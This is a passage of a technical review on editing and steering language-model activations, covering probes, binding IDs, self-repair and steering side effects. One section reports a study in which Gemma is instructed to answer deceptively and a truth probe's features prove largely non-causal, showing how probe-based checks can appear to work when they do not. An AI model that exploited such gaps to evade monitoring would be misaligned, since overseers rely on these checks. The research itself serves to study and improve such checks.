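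They computed an edit for each sentence in a pair and applied it to the other. If the edits changed only word order, the swap should make no difference. Edits applied to their own sentence succeeded in 94 to 100 percent of cases. The table gives the success rates for the swapped edits, with two figures per pair, one for each direction of the swap.

| Sentences contain | Adjective moves | Passive task | Present-tense task |
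|---|---|---|---|
| a prepositional phrase | later | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| a prepositional phrase | earlier | 3%, 0% | 3%, 7% |
| a relative clause | later | 0%, 3% | 4%, 38% |
| a relative clause | earlier | 53%, 7% | 39%, 61% |

With prepositional phrases, the edits clearly follow grammatical structure. The swapped edits are a control showing that an arbitrary change of a similar kind isn't enough. With relative clauses, some swapped edits worked in about half the cases, so word order or something else the two sentences share probably contributes.

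All these sentences came from a small grammar that generates a subject, a verb and an object, and can add adjectives, prepositional phrases and relative clauses. They lack the idioms, ellipsis and long-distance references found in natural text. The experiments also cover only one model, because they took more than 3,000 GPU hours, and other models may store words and structure differently.

### Changing the parse in BERT

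With an ambiguous sentence, researchers can change the structure without changing any words. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) uses sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling". The hidden word should be "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause.

The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from BERT's states how far apart two words are in the sentence's parse tree. Then, keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the states at one layer in many small steps until the probe's predictions matched one of the two parses. BERT's remaining layers processed the adjusted states as usual. This method only requires a probe that can measure progress towards the desired parse, whereas the edits to GPT-OSS assume that states are sums.

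In a 24-layer version of BERT, edits towards the plural parse made plural verbs more probable, significantly so at layers including 6 to 14. At layers 4 to 21, these edits raised the probability of plural verbs more than edits towards the singular parse did. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", where one parse calls for an adverb such as "immediately" and the other for a noun or pronoun such as "she". At layers 5 to 19, editing towards one parse rather than the other shifted BERT's predictions towards the kind of word that parse calls for.

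The effect of the edits depended heavily on the type of probe. Probes that predict a word's depth in the parse tree were also accurate, but edits based on them had no consistent effect. A probe can read depth from one word's state, while distance is a relation between two words. This suggests that BERT represents structure through relations between states, which would make structure hard to edit at a single token. But Tucker and colleagues edited all of a sentence's states together and didn't test single positions, so their results can't show how many tokens an edit needs to change.

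A second BERT model, further trained to answer questions, hardly responded to the edits. The researchers asked it, for example, who was desperate in "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge". The edits changed the parse that the probe recovered, but the model's answer depended more on which layer was edited than on which parse was chosen. The model's states thus contained information about sentence structure that it apparently used little, at least on these sentences.

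### Tying attributes to entities

Some relations between words are easier to localize. When a text places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to keep track of which country goes with which person. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this, mainly in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*

They proposed that the model marks both members of a pair with a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The state at "France" would then be approximately the sum of a vector for France and a vector for "first pair", and the state at "Alice" would include its own first-pair vector. To answer a question about Alice, the model would retrieve the country whose tag matches hers.

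If this is right, an edit can change the pairing without changing the names or the countries. The researchers estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference at "France" and subtracted it at "Thailand", which should swap the tags. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

| Edit | Question about Alice | Question about Bob |
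|---|---|---|
| none | 99% | 100% |
| tags swapped on the countries | 0% | 3% |
| tags swapped on the people | 0% | 1% |
| tags swapped on both | 97% | 99% |
| random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping the tags on either the countries or the people reversed the answers, and swapping both restored them. This is strong evidence that the tags determine the pairing and that the reversals did not come from some general disruption. It also shows that an edit at a few tokens can change a relation between words, although the tag on a person covered two positions, the name and the token after it.

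However, the experiment's setup made a local result more likely. Feng and Steinhardt froze the states of later words in the text, so an edit at "France" could not change the states at "Bob" or "Thailand" and affect the question through them. Their results show which states the model uses when it answers, but in an ordinary run the same edit could also spread through the rest of the text.

The tags depend little on where the words stand. When the researchers changed the positions that attention uses, so that the two people effectively traded places, the model's answers hardly changed. Tags from other tasks also worked, though less well. With three pairs of people and countries, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71 percent accuracy and tags from a set of biographies gave 47 percent, compared with 88 percent for tags from the people-and-countries task itself and about 33 percent for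 guessing. The researchers also found a question-answering task in which the model tied the attribute to the entity directly, so the mechanism isn't universal.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) suggest in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the tags largely record order. They found a subspace that mainly encodes whether an entity or attribute came first, second or third in the text, and editing it changed which attributes the model paired with which entities. This can be reconciled with the experiment on positions, because a state may keep the label "first" from an earlier layer even when an experimenter later changes the position at which attention reads it.

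### What a full stop holds

In a decoder, the full stop is the first token that can attend to a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested how much of the sentence the full stop's state contains in seven models, from GPT-2 XL to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For each model and layer, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state alone.

For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect in every model and at every layer tested, including the first. Lists of three to five nouns were typically reconstructed correctly in more than 85 percent of cases, and more complicated sentences in more than 50 percent. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right. A word's identity is therefore not stored only in its own token, even if editing that token is enough to change the word.

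The perfect scores are less impressive than they sound. With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, there are only 102,400 possible simple sentences, so about 17 bits are enough to identify one, and a state has thousands of numbers. One layer of attention can leave a faint trace of every word at the full stop, and a trained network can learn to read these traces whether or not the model uses them. McCoy and colleagues also note that reading information from a state doesn't show that the model uses it, which is one reason they then edited GPT-OSS directly.

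The full stop also seems to record word order better than grammar. Approximations with positional roles, such as "third from the left and fifth from the right", preserved much more of what the reconstruction network needed than those with grammatical roles. This held even when the researchers trained the network to output a parse tree instead of the sentence. Grammatical roles did better when the approximations covered all the tokens in GPT-OSS's tasks, so the full stop may hold a different kind of information from the words before it.

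Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the information at punctuation marks in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on short logic problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" The models had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and after training they were right at least 93 percent of the time.

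The researchers then zeroed states after one layer at a time. They counted punctuation as necessary if accuracy collapsed when they zeroed only the states at the full stops and the question mark, and as sufficient if accuracy stayed high when they zeroed all the other states.

| Model | Layers where punctuation was sufficient | Layers where it was also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 to 11 | 7 to 11 |
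| DeepSeek | first and last | first |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

GPT-2 is the clearest case, largely because of the question mark, which alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The question mark ends the prompt, so it would almost inevitably matter in late layers. Full stops alone were sufficient at layer 7, which is better evidence that they hold a usable summary.

The scattered layers in Gemma are hard to explain by storage. Each layer only adds to the state, so a summary that was usable after layer 12 should not disappear and return at layer 15. The pattern more probably arises because zeroing most of the states disrupts some layers more than others. Full stops also act as attention sinks in some models, so zeroing their states can do harm unrelated to their content.

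Patching avoids most of these problems. Chauhan and colleagues took a text with a first sentence such as "Dave is nice." and replaced the state at that sentence's full stop with the state from another text that began "Ben is purple." They then asked the model whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, about 20 percent of the answers fitted the other text when the patch was made at most layers, but around 60 percent did at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2. In both models, patching the sentence's words without the full stop had lost much of its effect by that layer. This suggests that information moves from the words to the full stop in the early layers and that later tokens then get it from there.

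In Gemma, patching the full stop had almost no effect. The researchers suggest this could be because Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model, or because the models differ in the maximum length of text they can process. The way the researchers trained the models could also be the cause, since they adjusted all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method for the other two. Comparing three models isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

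The same study also patched single words and found that changing a word at its own token worked mainly in the early layers. In rules such as "If Dave is nice then he is happy", the researchers replaced the state at "happy" with one from a rule that ended in "great". In GPT-2, about half of the answers followed the new word when the patch was in the first layer, but only about 5 percent did from layer 6 on. The effect fell at around layer 4 in DeepSeek and layer 7 in Gemma.

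Rules such as "All blue things are nice" seemed to behave differently. In all three models, at least about 40 percent of the answers fitted the new word at every layer, and in DeepSeek and Gemma the rate was constant. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that these models return to such rules in every layer. But a patch at "nice" after the last layer can't affect the answer, which the model predicts at the end of the question. The equally high rate there probably reflects how often the original answer already happened to fit the new word.

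## Why do some edits at a single token change nothing?

Suppose an experimenter edits the state at "author" in "The author that the teachers admire" to make the subject plural, and a decoder still continues with "is". If a path exists from the edited state to the prediction, the failure has four common explanations. Under each, a different change to the experiment should produce an effect.

| Explanation | Change that should produce an effect |
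|---|---|
| Other positions have already taken the number from "author" | make the edit at an earlier layer |
| Other positions hold the number independently of "author" | edit those positions as well |
| Later components make up for the edit | freeze those components at their unedited outputs |
| The edit missed the directions the model uses | replace the whole state at the same position and layer |

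Editing every position would work whether the other positions had copied the number from "author" or another word was a redundant cue. Editing "author" alone at an earlier layer helps distinguish these cases, because with a redundant cue that edit can fail even in the earliest layers. Freezing every later component would stop the edit from reaching the verb, so the experimenter has to freeze only the components suspected of compensating for the edit.

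### Other positions have already read the state

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured when later positions take information from a single token. The study examines how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. A typical conversation asks whether chess is a sport, gives "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then asks whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions differ in exactly one token. If $\ell$ is the log-odds of "Yes" as the second answer, the effect of the first answer is

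$$\kappa = \ell(\text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(\text{first answer No})$$

Armstrong calls this the coupling. It is negative when a first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely. The experiment covered 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, in 22 models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters.

To build a layer profile, Armstrong took the conversation with "No" and, at one layer, patched in the answer token's state from the conversation with "Yes". In later layers, that position computes what it would have computed after a "Yes". But later positions have already attended to the "No" in the layers before the patch, and the patch can't undo that. The share of the coupling that the patch reproduces therefore indicates how much of the effect moves from the answer token to later positions after that layer.

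Patching the starting vector, which is the same as changing the word, reproduced the whole coupling (shares of 0.996 to 1.011). The share then fell as later positions received the answer, at a depth that varied by model. In the Qwen models, it stayed near 1 until 35 to 65 percent of the way through the layers and then dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall after 15 to 30 percent and declined gradually. The same edit at the same layer can therefore appear to have very different effects in different models. At layer 15, a patch still carried at least 0.9 of the coupling in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but only 0.41 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

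The share doesn't always fall steadily. In the base version of Qwen3-4B, it rose as high as 1.35 in the middle layers, so the part of the effect that later positions had already picked up must have pushed the second answer the other way.

An edit at a single token can change little if it comes late. Armstrong found one direction in the states that separates "Yes" from "No" across topics, and replaced each state's coordinate along it with an average value. In Gemma-2-27B, making this edit only at the answer token, around layer 38, left 88% of the coupling, while making it at every position, throughout the layers where the share falls, left none. The single-token edit was weak because it came late. When the difference between the two answers was removed at only the answer token but in every layer, the coupling disappeared in all 22 models.

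An earlier experiment found a similar boundary for facts. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, gave three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the states at "Italy" with those at "France" from another prompt. Replacing the states in earlier layers changed the answer to "Paris", but when they were replaced in the top third of the layers, the models still answered "Rome".

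They also replaced the states at all previous tokens with random vectors of the same length. On the questions about capitals, this did no harm in roughly the last 30 percent of the layers, so the models hardly needed the earlier positions by then. On other tasks, the replacement was harmless only in later layers. When a math model solved sums such as "1+2+3=", for example, it was harmless only in the last 10 percent. The layer after which edits stop mattering therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

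### Other positions hold copies

In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. After five pairs such as "cat" and "CAT", a model turns "dog" into "DOG" without being told the task. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) looked for a representation of the task in the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer model. Their eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, writing it twice, counting its letters and doubling a number.

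A simple classifier identified the task from the state at the last token of the final example with 100 percent accuracy in every layer tested from layer 4 on. Cheng and Zhang then replaced that state with the average state from ten prompts for another task, but this did not make the model perform the other task at any of the 28 layers. Patching the first token of the new question didn't transfer the task at any layer either. The model also didn't need the state at the last example token for the original task, since accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they zeroed that state or filled it with random numbers at layer 14.

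Replacing the states at many positions at once could switch the task. The table gives the results for prompts that asked the model to write a word twice, edited with states from prompts that asked for capitals. Each figure comes from 50 cases.

| States replaced at layer 8 | Model follows the new task |
|---|---|
| all tokens in the examples | 96% |
| outputs of the examples | 94% |
| inputs of the examples | 0% |

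This was a favourable pair of tasks. Over all 56 ordered pairs, replacing the outputs transferred the task in 16.7 percent of cases on average, and only seven pairs reached 50 percent. Transfer depended heavily on the form of the answer. For example, it failed completely between writing a word in capitals and writing it in capitals with a full stop.

The scoring probably makes some of these figures hard to interpret. Each test kept the original task's input, and doubling is not defined for words, so transfer from doubling to the word tasks could not succeed. Putting a number in capitals leaves it unchanged, so the 100 percent transfer from capitals to doubling may show only that the model repeated its input.

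The replications used ten cases per model. Transfer was 60 percent in Llama-3.2-1B, 90 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 40 percent in Gemma-2-2B. With so few cases, a result of 40 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 17 to 69 percent.

Copies explain the failure at the last example well, because every example shows the task again. The model performed the tasks with 64 percent accuracy after one example and 94 percent after three. When Cheng and Zhang replaced random subsets of the roughly 19 output positions, transfer was at most 1 percent with seven positions, 10 percent with ten and 90 percent with all of them. They conclude that every output position contributes necessary information, but the model lost nothing when they destroyed one state. More likely, the untouched examples were enough to keep it on the original task.

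The study behind these results patched the end of the last example, the separator after it and the start of the new question, but not the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. An edit at that token alone can change the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) patched a single state there. When the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet and the patch came from a task that asked for capital letters, the model followed the patch with 77 percent accuracy. When both tasks were to pick an item from a list, the accuracy was 78 percent. Variengien and Winsor's request patching likewise changed which question the model answered by editing only the last position.

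How many positions an edit must cover also seems to depend on the task. According to *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), in a task that tests knowledge, information at the examples' answers converges on a single later state. In categorization tasks, which need several examples to establish the rule, patching the states at many examples' answers worked better than patching one state.

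### Later layers compensate

Self-repair happens when components in later layers respond to an edit in a way that offsets it. This can occur at the edited position itself. Copies of the information at other positions, by contrast, are available whether or not anyone makes an edit. The two can combine, since an attention head that takes over for another still needs to read the answer from some position.

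McGrath and colleagues named one form of self-repair the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. They measured each layer's importance at the last position of a prompt in two ways. They calculated the layer's direct effect on the top answer's logit by applying the model's output step to what the layer added. They also measured the total fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

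If replacing a layer's output also disrupts later layers, the total fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 percent of the loss, and its size was fairly predictable. At layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation that followed its removal. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout can't be the cause. The researchers conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network anyway, which would favour models that can cope with the loss. These experiments replaced only what one layer added to a state, so the 70 percent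 figure may not apply to an edit that replaces the whole state.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of all these model families showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than replaced the head's contribution.

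Part of the reason is that the model rescales its final state before the output. If a head supplies 0.5 of a logit of 4.5, and removing it makes the final state 5 percent shorter, rescaling raises the remaining 4 to about 4.2, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. This happens even if no other component changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

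Another part of the self-repair comes from components that normally counteract the removed head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the repair, though the neurons vary by prompt. Attention heads can also have this effect. For GPT-2 Small on sentences about Mary and John, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair to two heads that suppress names the model is about to predict.

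*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how well self-repair can hide a component's role. Three heads in GPT-2 Small do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three lowered the score difference between that name and the other one by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects.

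One method for finding backup heads measures the effect of removing each head, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed, and identifies backups as the heads whose effect grows. It separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing the main heads again while freezing the identified heads at their original outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name. This supports self-repair as the explanation, because the drop appeared once the backups could no longer respond.

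"Backup" suggests a component that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They had four models judge statements as true or false, found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict, and varied the strength of those neurons' signal, $\lambda$. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer favours either verdict, and at −1 it matches the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

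$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −3, the component lowers the right verdict's score by 2 in a normal run and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both runs, even though it looks like a backup that has just become active. If own is 3 instead, the component contributes nothing in a normal run, so the same rule can also produce what looks like a dormant backup.

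Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response examined, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. This is possibly because reversing a signal doesn't shorten the state the way removing it can.

Ahmad and colleagues propose this as a single explanation for self-repair, although Rushing and Nanda had thought that a single explanation was unlikely to exist. The evidence is good for the components tested, but it comes mainly from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights pointed to words about truth and falsehood. In GPT-2 Small's name task, three of the ten testable heads did not follow the rule.

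### The edit misses the directions the model uses

An edit to a subspace can also fail when the rest of the state still contains what the model needs. In BERT's last layers, edits along directions learned from nouns no longer reversed the verb's number, while edits along directions learned at the hidden verb did.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the state at the prompt's last token into features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the direction of an existing truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

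They then removed equally large sets of features at that position. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed the answer to 13 percent of the statements, and removing 54 changed 27 percent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. But removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24 percent, compared with 5 percent for the shared features, so an experimenter who checked only the probe would think the edit had worked.

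As expected, features chosen for their influence on the answer had more influence when removed. The gap was also smaller on data not used to choose the features, at 12.2 percent for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones. Still, an edit based on a probe can have little effect at a position the model uses. Replacing the whole state there is a better first test because it can't miss a direction. If the full replacement has an effect and the subspace edit doesn't, the problem is probably the choice of directions.

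### What a null result permits

A null result shows that the model could make the same prediction in that run without what the edit removed. If the edit replaced a whole state after layer 10, the result covers everything that differed between the old and new states, but only for the layers that follow. If the edit erased eight directions, the result covers only those eight.

When an edit at a single token changes nothing, the edited state may still have held the relevant information. In Cheng and Zhang's experiment, a classifier could identify the task perfectly from a state that could be removed from the model without harming its performance. The state may also have contributed to the normal run, with other parts of the model replacing its contribution after the edit. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can't always reveal whether a component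 has a role. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can give identical results until the experimenter removes the component that the backup replaces.

A null result is also uninformative if the method could not have detected an effect. With no successes in ten cases, the true rate could still be as high as 28 percent. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a study of models that discuss several candidates before choosing one, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) checked whether their probe design was too weak to detect a candidate. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, a small probe identified that candidate in 96.6 percent of cases. A probe of the same design identified the eventual answer in only 22.1 percent of cases, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing.

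To test whether the probe was too weak, an artificial answer signal was planted in the states. The probe detected it at a tenth of full strength, but the model's own signal might still take a form that the probe can't detect. Experiments that tried to change the answer by intervening on the states failed their own checks, so no conclusion was drawn from them.

A similar check is to make the edit at "author" before the first layer, in a sentence where no other word shows the subject's number. Replacing the starting vector for "author" with the one for "authors" is the same as typing the plural, so a model that handles agreement correctly should switch to "are". If it does, and the same procedure has no effect after layer 8, a fault in the procedure is unlikely to explain the failure at layer 8.

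## What unrelated behaviour changes when activations are steered?

A steering vector meant to make answers less toxic can also make them less fluent, less accurate or less relevant to the question. The size of the side effects depends on the vector's strength and on the layer and token positions where researchers add it.

### Where the vector is added

Researchers can steer activations at the prompt tokens, the generated tokens or both. Steering the prompt affects the answer mainly through the key-value cache, while steering the generated tokens also directly changes the states from which the model predicts each next word. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering the final input token with adding an instruction to the prompt. Both affect later tokens through attention and through any words they change.

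Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, varied the position but built the vector the same way each time. For each of 100 concepts, the vector was the average difference between the model's states on texts with and without the concept. They then looked for the smallest multiple of this vector at which most answers began to turn into nonsense or heavy repetition.

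| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| all prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| all generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| all tokens | 3 | 3 |

The models tolerated a vector 10 to 16 times as long when applied only at the last prompt token as when applied at every prompt token. Attention may be one reason. If a head puts a tenth of its attention on the steered token, changing that token's value by 1 changes the head's output by 0.1. Changing every token's value by 1 changes the output by 1, because the attention weights add up to 1.

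The high limit for generated tokens is more surprising, since the vector acts directly on every prediction after the first word. The generated tokens can still attend to an unsteered prompt, which may keep a short answer coherent. The limit could also be high because this setting leaves the attention sink at the first token alone. A large edit there can disturb every later position, and only the two settings with low limits steer that token. Steering all prompt tokens except the first would help separate these explanations.

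These limits don't show that steering a single token has fewer side effects for the same benefit. If a vector at one token has to be ten times as long to produce the intended effect, its higher limit is no advantage. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the limit for generated tokens might be lower in longer texts.

In both models, at each of two layers, the share of answers that expressed the concept rose with steering strength and then fell, while the share of corrupted answers kept rising. The choice of layer also matters, because an edit at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which attention can spread the change.

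Gao and colleagues argue that some interference between concepts is unavoidable. A state of 2,048 numbers can have at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more independent concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. Adding a vector for one concept then also moves the state along any concepts whose directions overlap with it. The overlap could be small, though, because the directions can still be nearly perpendicular.

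### Which generated tokens to steer

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only which generated tokens they steered. The edited state at token $t$ is

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the vector, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token is steered and 0 otherwise. They compared several rules for choosing the tokens, each set to steer the same share of them. One rule, taken from *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), chooses at random. Another steers tokens at which the model is uncertain about the next word. A third steers the tokens whose states are least aligned with the intended behaviour.

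The last of these rules can't distinguish a brief dip in alignment from a long one, so Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a version with memory. It steers each token with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is how far the current alignment falls short of its target, $\bar e_t$ is a running average of recent shortfalls, and the other terms are constants. A series of poorly aligned tokens therefore receives more steering than an isolated one.

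The table gives the perplexity of answers to ordinary instructions when the researchers steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language. They measured perplexity over whole answers, whereas Hao and Linzen measured it only on number-neutral words.

| Rule for choosing tokens | 20% steered | 50% steered | 80% steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 |
| uncertain next word | 24.8 | 28.1 | 36.2 |
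| least aligned | 23.1 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| least aligned, with memory | 22.8 | 23.9 | 26.5 |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every generated token was steered. The two alignment rules caused the least disturbance, yet with the smallest shares of tokens, their intended effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty rules. When the aim was to express fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens with the memory rule achieved 89 to 92 percent of the full effect in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

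This is probably because steering a token that already aligns with the target adds little, but still moves its state away from what the model normally produces. An AI judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one 56 percent of the time when the memory rule steered half the tokens, compared with 43 percent when every token was steered.

*Steer Where It Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take images and text. It kept the response fixed and measured how steering changed each token's probability, so differences in wording couldn't affect the comparison. Steering with constant strength changed the probabilities of many tokens that had little to do with the image. Steering more strongly at visually important tokens concentrated the changes on them. But this schedule identified those tokens using a benchmark's annotations, which aren't available in ordinary use.

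Other methods adjust the strength at each token instead of switching the vector on and off. In one design from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a token's alignment $\rho$ changes by $2\alpha(m-\rho)$ if it is below a boundary $m$. With $m = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, an alignment of −2 becomes 4, 0.9 becomes 1.1, and 2 stays the same. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains the strengths so that the edited states resemble those an instruction in the prompt would produce.

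### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is an instruction in the prompt. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares the two using an evaluation suite called SteerScope. It tests 19 activation methods, two ways of prompting and two ways of retraining on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The model had to bring each of 500 target concepts into its answers, although the more resource-intensive tests covered only 50.

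| Dimension | What the 15 metrics cover |
|---|---|
| intended effect | how clearly the answer expresses the concept |
| language quality | fluency |
| capabilities | relevance to the instruction, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following exact instructions |
| safety and reliability | compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones, truthfulness, two measures of social bias |
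| robustness | performance in other languages, amount of training data needed, sensitivity to the choice of training data |

Eleven of these metrics measure side effects. For each one, Yang and colleagues divided the loss relative to the unsteered model by the metric's range, then averaged the results:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{unsteered}} - x_j^{\text{steered}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$, arranged so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is its range. For example, if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2, it contributes a loss of 0.1 to the average.

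In both models, any activation method with a stronger intended effect than the better prompting method also had larger average side effects. The all-layer version of the method from *Steer Like the LLM* raised the concept score in the larger model by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12. It beat prompting on a narrower score that combined only concept expression, relevance and fluency, so its disadvantage appeared only when the evaluation included more side effects.

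Activation methods may still suit some purposes better than prompting. Some had stronger effects, though with more side effects, and their strength is adjustable, while the study tested only one version of the prompt. To check whether the result depended on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In 99.8 percent of them for the smaller model and 99.9 percent for the larger, no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects. These figures dropped to 89 and 92 percent when most of the weight fell on a few metrics.

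The choice of task probably inflates some of the side effects. A model that has to mention a concept in answers to unrelated questions will give less relevant answers even if the method works perfectly. The suite also used layer 20 for every single-layer method, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. Some methods might do better at another layer.

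Some weak vectors improved the model's scores on unrelated tests. In the smaller model, reversing such vectors removed the gains on a knowledge test or turned them into losses. Side effects can therefore depend on a vector's content as well as on how much it disturbs the model.

Side effects can also grow when the input changes. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the smaller model's results, on scales from 0 to 2, first for English and then averaged over the other languages.

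| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.96, 1.03 | 0.11, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| *Steer Like the LLM*, all layers | 1.31, 1.34 | 0.48, 0.58 | 0.07, 0.05 |
| average difference vector | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.27, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.58 |

The average difference vector worked equally well in the other languages, but its side effects more than doubled.

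### Forecasting side effects

Testing every vector this thoroughly takes a lot of work. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the results can be predicted from the unsteered model alone. It covers 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and the detection of harmful intent, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

They first measured the real side effects by steering one behaviour at a time, at every prompt and generated token, using five strengths. Another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours. They took the slope of each score against the steering strength as the effect of the steered behaviour on the scored one.

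Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Many side effects fit one pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which explained about 64 percent of the variance.

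Side effects between two behaviours depend on which one is steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs. People often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, but this can't work in general because the similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 percent. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict its effect on refusals.

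The forecasting method therefore represents the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$ estimates what the vector becomes after passing through the next four or five layers, and $r_j$ is the direction at that later layer that best predicts the score for behaviour $j$. Both $W$ and $r_j$ come from unsteered text.

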